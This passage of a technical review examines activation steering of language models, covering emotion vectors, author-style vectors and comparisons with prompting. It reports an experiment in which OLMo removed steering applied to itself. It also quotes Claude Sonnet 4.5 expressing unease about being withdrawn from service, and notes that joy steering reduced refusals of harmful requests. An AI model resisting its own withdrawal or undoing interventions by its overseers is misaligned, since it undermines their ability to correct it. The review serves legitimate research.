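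In a final experiment, OLMo could call a tool that removed steering from its next response. It called this tool in about 35% of rounds under strong negative steering, 21% under weaker negative steering, 7% with random vectors and 4 to 5% with positive steering. It also had a tool for applying steering to itself. After strong positive steering, it used this second tool at the first opportunity in 13.5% of conversations, not significantly more than the 10% in conversations without earlier steering.

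The removals resemble an animal's escape from something unpleasant, but this experiment lacked the control that made the zone experiment convincing. The gloomy text the model had written under steering was still in its context, and the vector was still active when it decided whether to call the tool. The model may have reset the system because its output looked faulty, or because negative valence makes words like "reset" more likely.

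### What the studies claim about feeling

None of these researchers claims to have shown that a model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person influenced by an emotion, and that depend on the model's representations of emotion concepts. They say this doesn't imply subjective experience. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that it may still be practical to reason about models as if they had emotions. Berg and Kaiser leave open whether any experience accompanies the effects they measured, and doubt that any behavioural result could settle the question.

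A model's statements about its own feelings are little help in determining what it feels, if anything, because training can shape them in either direction. When asked how it felt about Anthropic possibly withdrawing it from service, the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered that it had no strong sense of self-preservation, while the finished version wrote that there was "something unsettling about obsolescence". Across many prompts, the later training had increased the values along vectors such as "brooding" and "gloomy" and reduced those along "playful" and "enthusiastic". In Berg and Kaiser's experiment, OLMo removed negative steering and, in the same turn, wrote that it had no personal experiences.

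Goldenberg and Gross (2026), psychologists who study emotion, object even to the term "functional emotions" in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* They argue that emotions involve interpreting a situation and reorganising how a person processes it. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions about threats and prepares the body to act, and it lasts long enough to shape a whole episode. In their view, a vector that changes which words come next does none of this. They think Sofroniew and colleagues found the model's concepts of emotions rather than emotional states.

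The findings on attribution fit this objection well. The same vectors represent the emotions of the user, the assistant and fictional characters, and they respond mainly to whatever emotion matters for the next few words. A concept of fear would behave this way, because understanding anyone's fear requires it. Sofroniew and colleagues had already argued in the original study that whether a model has emotions as people do may not matter for understanding its behaviour. A model performs its tasks by playing the character of an assistant, and its concept of desperation affects what that character does.

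Goldenberg and Gross argue less convincingly that a fear vector is too consistent to be an emotion. They cite brain studies in which the same emotion produces different patterns of activity on different occasions. But the researchers obtained each vector by averaging over 1,200 stories, and an average can be computed however much the individual cases differ. Comparing models with brains on this point would require measuring how much activations vary between instances of the same emotion.

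They also state that nothing in the model narrows attention or changes how it weighs incoming information, because every pass through the network runs the same fixed sequence of computations. The sequence is fixed, but the weight an attention head gives each token depends on the activations, so an added vector can change it. Researchers could measure whether a "terrified" vector makes Claude's attention heads concentrate on signs of danger. Goldenberg and Gross say they would accept a lasting reorganisation of this kind as evidence of emotion, even without a body or conscious feeling. The hidden valence in Berg and Kaiser's experiments does outlast the steering, but so far they have shown only that it changes a choice, not that it changes how the model processes everything else.

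## Writing style and authorship: one direction or many

Sentiment ranges from positive to negative, but an author's style has no natural opposite. It combines habits of vocabulary, sentence length, punctuation, tone and organisation, which can all vary separately. To compute a style vector for an author, a researcher has to choose comparison texts and subtract their representations from those of the author's texts. The vector will contain every systematic difference between the two sets of texts.

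A single vector can represent a style with many parts. Suppose one coordinate of an activation represents sentence length and another represents sarcasm, and an author's short, sarcastic sentences correspond to (−2, 1). Adding (−2, 1) is the same as adding (−2, 0) and (0, 1) at the same layer. But the single vector fixes the proportions of the two habits, so it adds the same mixture to an email as to a joke. Several vectors are useful if the right mixture depends on the text, or if measuring the parts separately gives a better estimate of the mixture.

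### Separating an author from a subject

Authors differ in what they write about as well as in how they write. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, express this as

T_a(t) = ∫ S_a(t | c) dC_a(c)

Here C_a describes the content author a tends to choose, S_a(t | c) is the probability that the author expresses content c as text t, and T_a describes the resulting texts. A researcher sees only samples from T_a, so a classifier could recognise a gardening writer by the word "roses" and fail when the same person writes about a boat trip.

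To reduce this problem, Wang, Lau and colleagues had a language model rewrite each passage as plain statements, used these to find directions for content, and removed the main ones before training a model to recognise authors. They kept the rest because an author's choice of subject can also be a useful clue. Their method improved on the best existing one by up to 29% on texts from literature, social media and news.

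Style vectors can use such rewrites too, by keeping what the rewrite removes. Suppose the activation for an author's text is c + s, where c is content and s is style. A paraphrase has the activation c′ + m, where m is the style of the model that wrote it. Subtracting gives

(c − c′) + (s − m)

If the paraphrase keeps the content and adds no style of its own, only s remains. Defining a writing style by paired paraphrases is therefore better in principle than averaging over unrelated texts, because each text's subject cancels within its own pair.

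### Vectors for individual users

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, computed a vector for each user from texts the user had written, such as headlines, and the inputs that prompted them, such as the articles. They had GPT-3.5 answer the same inputs and treated its answers as neutral. They then ran Llama-2-7B-chat on each input twice, once followed by the user's text and once by GPT-3.5's answer. They subtracted the last-token activation for GPT-3.5's answer from the one for the user's text, averaged the differences over the user's history, and steered Llama with the resulting vector at one layer.

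The vectors capture differences between users' habits, not just a general difference between people and GPT-3.5. One user often followed a colon with "Tips for" or "What Parents Need to Know". The tokens that best matched this user's vector included the colon, "for" and "ips", the end of "Tips". The steered model wrote "Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: Tips and Strategies for Parents". When the researchers clustered the users' vectors, one cluster contained people who began headlines with a number and ended them with a note such as "(PHOTOS)".

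In *From Profiles to Steering Vectors*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave each user several vectors because the same person may write differently in an email and a forum post. They clustered a user's past prompts by vocabulary and computed a vector for each cluster by contrasting the user's own texts with answers that Llama 3 8B wrote after seeing examples from other users. For a new prompt, they added the nearest cluster's vector at one layer and a general vector for the user at another.

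Both studies compared steering with retrieval, which puts some of the user's earlier texts in the prompt. The table gives ROUGE-L scores, which measure how many words the output shares, in the same order, with the text the user wrote. The Llama 2 scores come from Zhang, Liu and colleagues, and the Llama 3 scores come from Chen and colleagues.

| Task | Llama 2, no personalisation | Llama 2, best retrieval | Llama 2, user vector | Llama 3, no personalisation | Llama 3, retrieval | Llama 3, user vector | Llama 3, cluster and general vectors |
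|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.131 | 0.113 | 0.152 | 0.164 |
| Scholarly titles | 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.137 | 0.388 | 0.194 | 0.394 | 0.430 |
| Product reviews | 0.138 | 0.139 | 0.145 | 0.073 | 0.066 | 0.121 | 0.129 |
| Reddit posts | 0.130 | 0.126 | 0.136 | 0.073 | 0.079 | 0.088 | 0.095 |

Steering did better than retrieval on every task, but retrieval was a weak baseline. It lowered Llama 3's score on three of the four tasks and halved it for titles, which suggests that the added examples interfered with the task. Steering's gains also depend on the model. For titles, a user vector raised Llama 2's score by 26% and Llama 3's by only 1.5%. ROUGE-L doesn't distinguish style from format, so some of Llama 2's gain may have come from making its answers look more like titles in general.

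Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-5 to rate how well the outputs matched each user, on a scale from 1 to 5. For titles, the average was 1.13 without personalisation, 1.47 with retrieval, 2.02 with a single user vector and 2.16 with their method. Both steering methods scored higher than retrieval, but even the better one was far from imitating users convincingly.

The evidence that a user needs several vectors is limited. Removing the cluster vectors lowered the score for titles from 0.430 to 0.410, but it also removed any contrast between users, leaving only the general vector. The closest test of the clusters used product reviews, where adapting the number of clusters to the data gave a score of 0.129, compared with 0.123 for a fixed number.

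Chen and colleagues computed the general vector with a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates an activation as a weighted sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They averaged the feature weights over the user's texts and converted the result back into an activation. This conversion is linear, so the result equals the average of the reconstructed activations. If the reconstructions are accurate, it should be almost the same as the plain average of the original activations, which Jorgensen and colleagues found to be dominated by an offset that all texts share. Yet in a comparison on titles, the plain average scored 0.383 and the autoencoder's version 0.406. The difference presumably comes from what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Chen and colleagues think the autoencoder removes subject matter, and their vectors did hold up better when they changed the topics in a user's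 history, but this doesn't explain how the removal works.

### Seven aspects of an author's style

*Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (Tran, Bao and Carpuat, 2026) introduces A3S, a method that divides style into seven aspects from rhetoric and composition theory before computing any vectors. For each aspect, the model rewrites a sample of the author's text with that aspect reversed.

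| Aspect | Example of a reversal |
|---|---|
| Tone | Funny to serious |
| Diction | Technical to conversational |
| Perspective | First person to third person |
| Structure | Digressive to concise and linear |
| Figurative language | Metaphorical to literal |
| Syntax | Long, complex sentences to short ones |
| Surface | Emojis and capitals to standard prose |

With y as the author's text, y_dk as the kth of four rewrites for aspect d, and h as the average activation over all tokens, the aspect's vector is

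s_d = (1/4) Σₖ [h(y) − h(y_dk)]

Anyone reproducing this should check how the rewrites were sampled. The paper describes four rewrites per aspect but says the model always generated the most probable token, which would normally produce the same rewrite four times.

Averaging the aspect vectors could cancel coordinates on which they disagree. Tran and colleagues therefore adapted a technique for merging trained models:

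s = Σ_d (R_d + A_d) ⊙ s_d

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. R_d gives more weight to coordinates where aspect d has a larger value than the other aspects, and A_d is the cosine between s_d and the others combined. For example, the aspect vectors (4, 3) and (4, −1) have an average of (4, 1), where the second coordinate is 0.25 times the first. R is (0.5, 0.75) for the first aspect and (0.5, 0.25) for the second, and A is 0.63 for both. The merged vector is about (9.0, 3.3), where the ratio is 0.36, so it keeps more of what is distinctive about the first aspect than the average does. The full method also discards the less important half of the coordinates and searches for the greatest steering strength that can be used on each text before the output breaks down.

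Tran and colleagues tested A3S by having Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B rewrite one author's text in another's style. They used 3,600 pairs from Reddit, 1,496 from Twitter and 100 longer Reddit posts. They applied four of the seven aspects (figurative language, tone, perspective and structure) because this combination worked best on development data.

The table shows the Reddit results for Qwen. LUAR and StyleCAV are networks for comparing authors and styles mostly independently of topic, and a score of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine of zero. Meaning is the output's similarity to the source text, and overlap is the share of wording the output has in common with the target author's sample. TinyStyler is a separate, smaller model trained for this task, partly on the same Reddit collection.

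| Method | LUAR | StyleCAV | Meaning | Overlap | Length relative to source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the author's sample | 0.770 | 0.737 | 0.607 | 0.411 | 14.26 |
| Prompt describing the author's register | 0.653 | 0.533 | 0.796 | 0.074 | 25.56 |
| Prompt describing the A3S aspects | 0.653 | 0.478 | 0.662 | 0.113 | 17.30 |
| Style vector contrasted with other styles | 0.651 | 0.512 | 0.729 | 0.057 | 2.24 |
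| Single vector contrasted with neutral text | 0.660 | 0.655 | 0.770 | 0.045 | 1.58 |
| TinyStyler | 0.648 | 0.788 | 0.735 | 0.068 | 4.40 |
| A3S | 0.665 | 0.678 | 0.821 | 0.044 | 1.26 |

The prompt with the author's sample scored highest on LUAR by copying the sample. A3S improved on the other prompts without copying, and it preserved meaning best. TinyStyler's higher StyleCAV score is hard to interpret because TinyStyler was built with embeddings of the same kind and its outputs were over four times as long as the source. In 210 human judgments of short Reddit texts, people preferred A3S 114 times and TinyStyler 71 times, with 25 ties.

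The most relevant comparison for choosing between one vector and many is between A3S and the single vector contrasted with neutral text. With Qwen, A3S did only slightly better on style. With Llama, the gain in StyleCAV was larger, from 0.552 to 0.676 on Reddit and from 0.567 to 0.763 on Twitter, but the meaning score on Twitter fell from 0.704 to 0.551. When both methods used the same search for the best strength on Qwen's development data, A3S scored 0.756, compared with 0.712 for the single vector, and also preserved meaning better. A3S needed five to six times as many tokens, mostly for the rewrites, which are done only once for each author.

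Further tests on Llama suggest that a single aspect can provide much of the benefit. The StyleCAV scores in these tests seem to be plain cosines, so they are lower than those in the table. The single vector with a neutral contrast scored 0.055, while the vector for figurative language alone scored 0.463. Adding tone raised this to 0.483, and the chosen four aspects reached 0.485, but all seven together scored only 0.388. Using a contrasting text that reverses a feature of the author's style therefore seems to matter more than dividing the style into many parts. Sarcastic writing, for example, differs more from a sincere rewrite than from a neutral one, which may give a clearer signal.

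The rewrites also did not always isolate the intended aspect. GPT-4.1 rated how much each rewrite changed six of the aspects. The intended aspect changed most in 98.5% of vocabulary rewrites, but in only 50.5% of figurative language rewrites and 25.5% of structure rewrites. Yet the vocabulary vector scored 0.310 for style, lower than the figurative language and structure vectors. Except for tone, the most effective vectors came from rewrites that often changed several aspects at once.

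### What the aspects share and where they conflict

Tran and colleagues found that the vectors for different aspects of an author's style pointed in broadly similar directions. They took the first principal component as the shared part and removed it. Afterwards, 60% of the vector pairs had negative cosines, and perspective and structure tended to oppose syntax and vocabulary. They concluded that the aspects of an author's style have a common component but conflict in their details.

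The negative cosines are weaker evidence of conflict than they seem, because removing a shared part tends to make cosines negative whatever the vectors represent. For example, the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8, but removing their shared part, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. If six vectors of equal length had one common part and otherwise unrelated remainders, removing the common part would give every pair a cosine of about −0.2. The 40% of pairs whose cosines did not become negative are more informative, because they show that some aspects have more in common than the shared part.

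Steering gives better evidence that the remainders matter. On Llama's development data, the shared part alone gave a StyleCAV score of 0.267. Adding the merged remainders raised it to 0.339, and subtracting them lowered it to 0.153. Both changes lengthen the vector by a similar amount, so a stronger intervention can't explain the difference. The remainders alone scored −0.166, so they help only when combined with the shared part. Merging the full aspect vectors also worked better than averaging them, scoring 0.378 against 0.317 at the same strength.

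### Formality, register and literary period

Formality looks like a simpler property than an author's style, so Tran and colleagues expected A3S to have less of an advantage on it. They tested this on answers from Yahoo's question-and-answer site. When Llama made texts more formal, A3S and the single vector had almost equal StyleCAV scores, 0.568 and 0.563. The scores were 0.772 and 0.457 when it made texts more informal, a larger gap than on any of the three authorship tasks with the same model. The researchers describe the gains on formality as smaller overall, but the result for informal texts doesn't fit that description. Informal writing online may combine many features, such as slang, missing capitals and exclamation marks.

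Other work suggests that a direction for formality can apply across languages. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) used sparse autoencoder features for informal register to change the formality of text in nine languages, including Amharic and Georgian, which were not used to find the features. About 90% of outputs stayed in the intended language. Most of the others switched to English, and switches were more common when the steering made text more informal. Steering with the informality features thus seems to push some text toward English, much as steering with a sentiment vector can push text toward the topic of food.

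Steering a customer service reply should change its tone but not its facts. In *Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization for Style-Controllable and Fact-Preserving Generation in Agentic Conversational AI*, Shrivastava, Nandu and Mundotiya (2026) steered six Llama models with 1 to 13 billion parameters towards formal or empathetic replies. They replaced names, products and order numbers with placeholders before steering and restored them afterwards, which kept these details out of the style vector. The replies contained slightly more of the correct details than with steering alone (an improvement of 0.225 standard deviations).

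*LITERARYBIGFIVE* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes style along five axes: Classicism, ornateness, narrativity, emotionality and analyticity. The Classicism axis represents literary period through the complex sentences and historical vocabulary of the 18th and 19th centuries. For each axis, the researchers chose books that show the quality strongly and had GPT-4 write a neutral version of each passage. They report that authors' positions on the axes correlate strongly with literary consensus. Comparing the two versions should cancel content that appears in both, such as a carriage, but not if GPT-4 modernises the carriage into a car. The Classicism axis may also include habits of the selected authors that are unrelated to their period, a problem that also affected the Shakespeare probe.

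### Testing the case for paired paraphrases

The argument for paired paraphrases holds only if the contents c and c′ are the same, and the studies don't always ensure this. In the work of Zhang, Liu and colleagues, GPT-3.5's answers are not paraphrases. It writes a product review from the description, the rating and the user's summary, without seeing the user's review, so it can't know, for example, that a kettle leaked on the second day. Averaging over many reviews should cancel out such one-off events, but not subjects the user often mentions, such as their children.

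A3S uses actual rewrites, but some of its prompts encourage changes in content. The tone prompt, for example, includes an instruction to make an angry text calm but none to keep the meaning. The figurative language prompt does include an instruction to keep the meaning, but also one to add "rich sensory detail" to plain text, which the model has to invent. GPT-4.1 rated changes in style, not in meaning, so its ratings don't show how much the content changed. The premise that a rewrite changes only style is safest for properties like formality, which can change while the facts stay the same.

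The premise that the paraphrasing model adds no style of its own is harder to defend. Its style, m, is subtracted in computing every author's vector, so the vectors would share a component even if the authors had nothing in common. Zhang, Gao and colleagues found such a component in all five of their raw axes, interpreted it as general expressiveness, and removed it. Tran and colleagues call the shared part of their aspect vectors an authorship backbone, but acknowledge that it could partly reflect the model that wrote the rewrites.

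In the first of these studies, repetition could also be a simpler explanation for the shared component. Zhang, Gao and colleagues recorded activations after the model had read the neutral passage followed by either the original or the neutral passage again, so one side of every pair repeated a passage word for word. A model may represent repetition strongly, whatever the style.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues provide some counterevidence. Steering still improved the results when they replaced GPT-3.5 with other models. The vectors therefore don't depend on the quirks of one model, although chat models may share many stylistic traits. In their data, a probe could distinguish users' texts from GPT-3.5's at every layer, with an AUC above 0.85, but it could have been detecting the user's style, GPT-3.5's or both.

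Whether the paraphraser's style is a defect depends on the purpose of the vector. To imitate a person, a model has to drop its own style as well as adopt the person's, so subtracting m can help, which may be why A3S needed the shared part. To describe how two authors differ, m is irrelevant, and subtracting one author's vector from the other's removes it: (s₁ − m) − (s₂ − m) = s₁ − s₂. Comparing the shared part across many authors would be a direct check on what it represents. If it were nearly the same for people who write very differently, it would be more likely to represent the paraphrasing model than anyone's authorship.

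## What steering with style vectors does to the text

A vector that separates angry texts from joyful ones may have no effect on what a model writes, or may change the tone only by ruining the text. Konen and colleagues tested how style vectors affect output in 2024 with Alpaca-7B, the small model they had used for their probes. They assembled 50 factual prompts with one correct answer, such as "Who painted the Mona Lisa?", and 49 subjective prompts that leave room for opinion or invention, such as "What do German bread rolls taste like?" They added style vectors at layers 18 to 20, then scored the answers for sentiment with VADER, a program that applies fixed rules to the words in a text, and for emotion with a neural classifier.

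On the subjective prompts, the Yelp vectors changed the sentiment of the answers, and they were better at making answers positive than negative. Activation-based vectors had more effect than trained ones. The emotion vectors also raised the scores for their target emotions. On the factual prompts, the scores hardly changed. Konen and colleagues welcome this because a question about the boiling point of water needs a neutral answer. But an answer like "Paris" has almost no room for tone. The scores also measured tone rather than accuracy, so they don't show whether the answers stayed correct.

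In the published examples, steering changed the events in a story as well as the phrasing, as expected when the model has to invent them. With the positive vector, a model asked for a holiday anecdote described a happy family trip to the beach. With the negative vector, it described a trip ruined by racist abuse and a physical attack. Steering had a milder effect on a question about handling a rude customer. The joy vector produced an apologetic, helpful answer, and the anger vector produced a polite answer that was firm about respect.

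If λ is too large, the model repeats itself. One answer steered towards sadness broke down into "sadly sadly sadly". With trained emotion vectors, the classifier's scores suggested that steering worked for four of the six emotions, but at λ = 0.75 and above the outputs were mostly repeated keywords. Unreadable text can therefore still get a high classifier score. The trained vectors came from only 89 comments, and this shortage of data was probably part of the problem. Activation-based vectors built from the same comments made answers to subjective prompts lean towards joy, whatever the target emotion.

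An appendix on the effect of λ contains an apparent mistake. It presents a headphone review as an example of steering towards negative sentiment, but all the printed outputs are positive. The review is very positive at λ = 0, stays enthusiastic at 0.6 and 1.2, and becomes the word "great" repeated at 1.9. The researchers probably used the positive vector or printed its outputs by mistake. The example still shows the text breaking down at high strengths, but it is not evidence that a larger λ makes text more negative.

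### What human readers perceived

Diallo and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, asked people to judge the results. They used Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored, a modified version of Meta's Llama 3, because it had responded best to steering in preliminary tests. They added vectors at every layer and generated texts for 19 prompts, with six target emotions and eight strengths from λ = 0 to 0.35 for each prompt. Higher strengths had often made the text incoherent in preliminary tests.

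The 190 raters were native English speakers who had passed a short test of recognising emotions in text. Ten of them rated the 48 texts for each prompt, in random order. They judged how strongly each text conveyed each of the six emotions and how comprehensible it was, on scales from 0 to 7. The table gives the average rating of the target emotion for the five emotions that responded to steering. It also gives the average comprehensibility rating for three of those five.

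| Average rating | λ = 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.91 | 1.11 | 1.97 | 1.63 | 2.34 | 2.95 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Disgust | 0.75 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 1.98 | 3.21 | 4.54 | 4.60 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.17 | 2.53 | 4.03 | 4.50 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.46 | 3.57 | 3.81 | 4.11 | 4.28 | 4.63 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 1.34 | 1.96 | 2.30 | 2.92 | 3.23 | 3.68 | 3.54 |
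| Comprehensibility, anger vector | 5.91 | 5.90 | 5.79 | 5.66 | 5.58 | 5.16 | 5.00 | 4.10 |
| Comprehensibility, disgust vector | 5.83 | 5.86 | 5.87 | 5.70 | 4.97 | 4.66 | 3.47 | 2.77 |
| Comprehensibility, fear vector | 5.79 | 5.78 | 5.84 | 5.69 | 5.43 | 5.22 | 4.90 | 4.11 |

People clearly noticed the steering. The fear vector raised the average fear rating from 0.85 to 4.80, while the joy vector lowered it from 1.00 to 0.20. The vectors therefore serve as controls for one another, since general disruption would not move the same rating in opposite directions. Joy ratings started much higher than those for other emotions because the model's ordinary writing is already cheerful, which left less room for the joy vector to raise them.

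Steering strongly enough to produce the largest effects also damaged the text. Diallo and colleagues recommend strengths (λ) of about 0.15, which left comprehensibility almost unchanged but raised the target emotions by only 0.7 to 1.3 points. The right compromise depends on the emotion. At λ = 0.25, the fear vector raised fear by 3.2 points and lowered comprehensibility by 0.6, while the disgust vector raised disgust by 3.8 points and lowered comprehensibility by 1.2. For joy and sadness, text quality declined slightly, and only at the highest strengths.

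Steering towards surprise did not work, and the average surprise rating fell from 1.47 to 1.18. The vector still affected the text, since quality fell more steeply with surprise and disgust than with the other emotions. A shortage of examples can't explain the failure, because GoEmotions has seven times as many comments for surprise as for fear. The way the category is defined may be partly responsible. The standard mapping of GoEmotions labels to Ekman's emotions counts confusion, curiosity and realisation as surprise, while its disgust category contains only the disgust label. A vector averaged over such different reactions may not point towards any of them.

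The anger vector raised the disgust rating almost as much as the anger rating, by 1.98 points compared with 2.19. In one example at λ = 0.2, the model described a typical day for a family in the 1980s. Without steering, the father had an office job and the evening ended with television and perhaps a board game. With the anger vector, the children had to wear the same clothes every day, and the mother did the laundry by hand because the family couldn't afford a washing machine. Nobody in the story is angry, and the narrator doesn't sound angry. The hardship might make a reader angry, but it could equally suggest sadness or disgust. Steering also changed the facts of the story, which doesn't fit the researchers' comparison of style to a filter that leaves the facts alone.

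### Effect sizes and automatic scores

The study's abstract reports large effect sizes for the target emotion, meaning that perceived disgust and fear depended strongly on which of the six vectors the researchers had added. Partial eta squared, the share of variation that a factor explains after setting aside the variation that other factors explain, is 0.616 for disgust and 0.540 for fear. These values are easy to misread as effects of steering strength because they directly follow a claim about it. The values for steering strength are 0.291 for disgust and 0.113 for fear.

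The smaller values are averages over all six vectors, so they don't show that strength matters little for a given vector. Across all six, the fear rating rose only from 0.94 at λ = 0 to 1.64 at λ = 0.35, because most of the vectors were not meant to add fear and some reduced it. The average ratings in the table are therefore a better guide to what a user of the fear vector would see.

The study's correlation of 0.776 between human and automatic ratings is for emotional intensity, although the abstract describes it as agreement about quality. For each emotion, the researchers correlated the average human rating with the average classifier score across the eight steering strengths. The correlations were 0.985 for disgust, 0.973 for fear, 0.971 for sadness, 0.813 for joy, 0.758 for anger and 0.157 for surprise, with a mean of 0.776.

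These correlations show that the two sets of averages tend to rise together, but they don't show whether people and the classifier agree about individual texts. For texts steered towards anger, the classifier's anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while its disgust score rose from 0.2 to just over 0.5. Based on the classifier alone, the anger vector appears to have produced mostly disgust. Human and automatic ratings of comprehensibility began to fall at about the same steering strength, but the automatic ratings came from the same model that wrote the texts.

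### Why λ means different things in different studies

Konen and colleagues used values of λ around 1, while Diallo and colleagues went no higher than 0.35. The effect of λ depends on the vector's length and the number of layers that receive the vector, so the later study's smaller values do not necessarily mean weaker steering.

The difference of means in the earlier example, v = (3, 4), has length 5. Both teams added the raw difference, so λ = 1 adds (3, 4) and moves an activation by the full distance between the two class averages. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, first divided each vector by its length, so a coefficient of 1 adds only (0.6, 0.8), and the same change requires a coefficient of 5.

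In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) also used vectors of length 1, but multiplied them by a chosen factor and by the highest value along the direction in a set of test texts. If that value were 8, a factor of 1 would add a vector of length 8. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) scaled a probe's direction so that a coefficient of 1 adds a vector as long as the distance between the class averages along that direction.

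Steering every layer at a small λ can be a larger intervention than steering a few layers at a large λ, because the residual stream carries each addition forward. If every layer used the same vector v, steering three layers at λ = 1 would add 3v in total, while steering all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B would add 4.8v at λ = 0.15 and 11.2v at λ = 0.35. These totals are only a rough guide, because the real vectors differ between layers and later layers transform what earlier ones pass on.

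| Study | Vector | Layers steered | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Konen and colleagues | Raw difference | 18 to 20 | Examples at 0.8 to 1.6; one answer broke down at 1.9 |
| Diallo and colleagues | Raw difference | All | Text quality declined above about 0.15 to 0.2 |
| Banayeeanzade and colleagues | Length 1 | A few middle layers | Worked at about 1 to 8 |
| Banayeeanzade and colleagues | Length 1 | All | Worked at about 0.2 to 0.8, with damage to the text |
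| Wu and colleagues | Length 1, times the highest value along the direction | One | Best of 14 factors for each concept |
| Herbster and colleagues | Probe direction, scaled to the distance between classes | One | Chosen to keep coherence at 90% or more of the unsteered model's |

Steering strengths would be easier to compare if researchers reported the added vector's length as a fraction of a typical activation's length, as Sofroniew and colleagues did for Claude. The same fraction would still have different effects on different styles. Konen and colleagues used λ = 1.6 for Shakespearean English but 0.8 for modern English. They suspected that modern English tolerates less steering because it is closer to the model's own style.

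### Steering compared with prompting

As a baseline, Konen and colleagues asked the model for a tone directly, adding a sentence such as "Write the answer in a positive manner." The request had only a minimal effect on sentiment but a much stronger one on emotion. This was a fairly weak test of prompting because it used one wording, no examples and a model that followed instructions poorly by later standards. Diallo and colleagues had no prompting condition, so we can't tell from their study whether people would have noticed a bigger change from a simple request than from steering.

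Wu and colleagues ran a much larger comparison on the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. They took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from a list of features found by sparse autoencoders, and tested how well each method could bring a concept into replies to unrelated instructions. A language model rated every reply from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low. The researchers also tested how well most of the methods could detect a concept in a text.

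| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for detection and steering together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Classifier that counts words | 0.914 | not applicable |

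The difference of means, the method behind most style vectors, detected concepts best, but its steering score was only about a quarter of the score for prompting. The probe detected concepts almost as well but steered even worse. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) also warns of this gap between detection and steering for emotions. Counting words scored within 0.03 of the best detector, which adds to the doubt about how much the model's own processing contributed to the high AUC of Konen and colleagues' probes.

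Prompting also gained more from the larger model, rising from about 0.7 to 1.07, while the difference of means scored between 0.16 and 0.32 on both models. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but they give no reason to expect that steering will catch up as models get better at following instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, challenged the result for sparse autoencoders. When they selected and labelled the features using supervision, steering improved greatly and came close to LoRA, but LoRA itself had scored well below prompting.

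AxBench scores probably understate how well vectors steer style, because most of the benchmark's concepts are subjects rather than tones. A reply about tax forms that keeps mentioning a bridge is likely to lose marks for relevance, but one that is angry throughout can still be useful. Banayeeanzade and colleagues offer a better comparison because they studied emotions. They steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards as many as eight emotions, then had GPT-4o identify the emotion in each open-ended answer and rate the answer's fluency and coherence from 1 to 5.

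| Method | Answers with the target emotion | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | not applicable | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Instruction, high intensity | 77.5% | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Instruction with examples, high intensity | 87.3% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Difference of means, two layers, coefficient 5 | 74.6% | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Probe direction, all layers, coefficient 0.55 | 72.7% | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Probe direction, all layers, coefficient 0.80 | 92.4% | 2.4 | 1.7 |
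| Fine-tuning on examples | 73.5% | 4.8 | 4.3 |

Steering did far better here than on AxBench. It succeeded nearly as often as a plain instruction, though it produced somewhat worse text. It beat an instruction with examples only at a strength that made the answers barely coherent. Three other models, including a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, showed the same general pattern. In a small human study, five of the researchers each compared 200 pairs of answers. Like GPT-4o, they preferred prompting with examples and ranked steering at two layers second, but by smaller margins.

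Banayeeanzade and colleagues also report that vectors from GoEmotions worked better than vectors from their own synthetic data, which included pairs of neutral and emotional versions of the same sentence. This seems to count against using paired texts, but the result may depend on where and how the researchers steered. When they steered at all layers with a coefficient of 0.55, answers scored 4.5 for fluency with a vector from the pairs but only 1.6 with one from GoEmotions. The two vectors came from different tokens, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pairing either.

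Emotional steering also affected accuracy and safety. Steering Llama toward joy or anger made it less likely to correct a false claim in a question, so factual answers that keep a neutral tone may still be less accurate. Steering toward joy also made the model refuse fewer harmful requests. A prompt asking for joy had a similar effect, so the problem isn't specific to vectors.

### Whether vectors give finer control

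The main argument for vectors is that λ can take any value, while a prompt offers only steps such as "positive" and "very positive". Diallo and colleagues add that a vector can capture a style from examples even if the style is hard to describe, and Konen and colleagues point out that users can combine vectors with prompts. Neither group compared λ with graded prompts, so their evidence doesn't show that vectors offer finer control.

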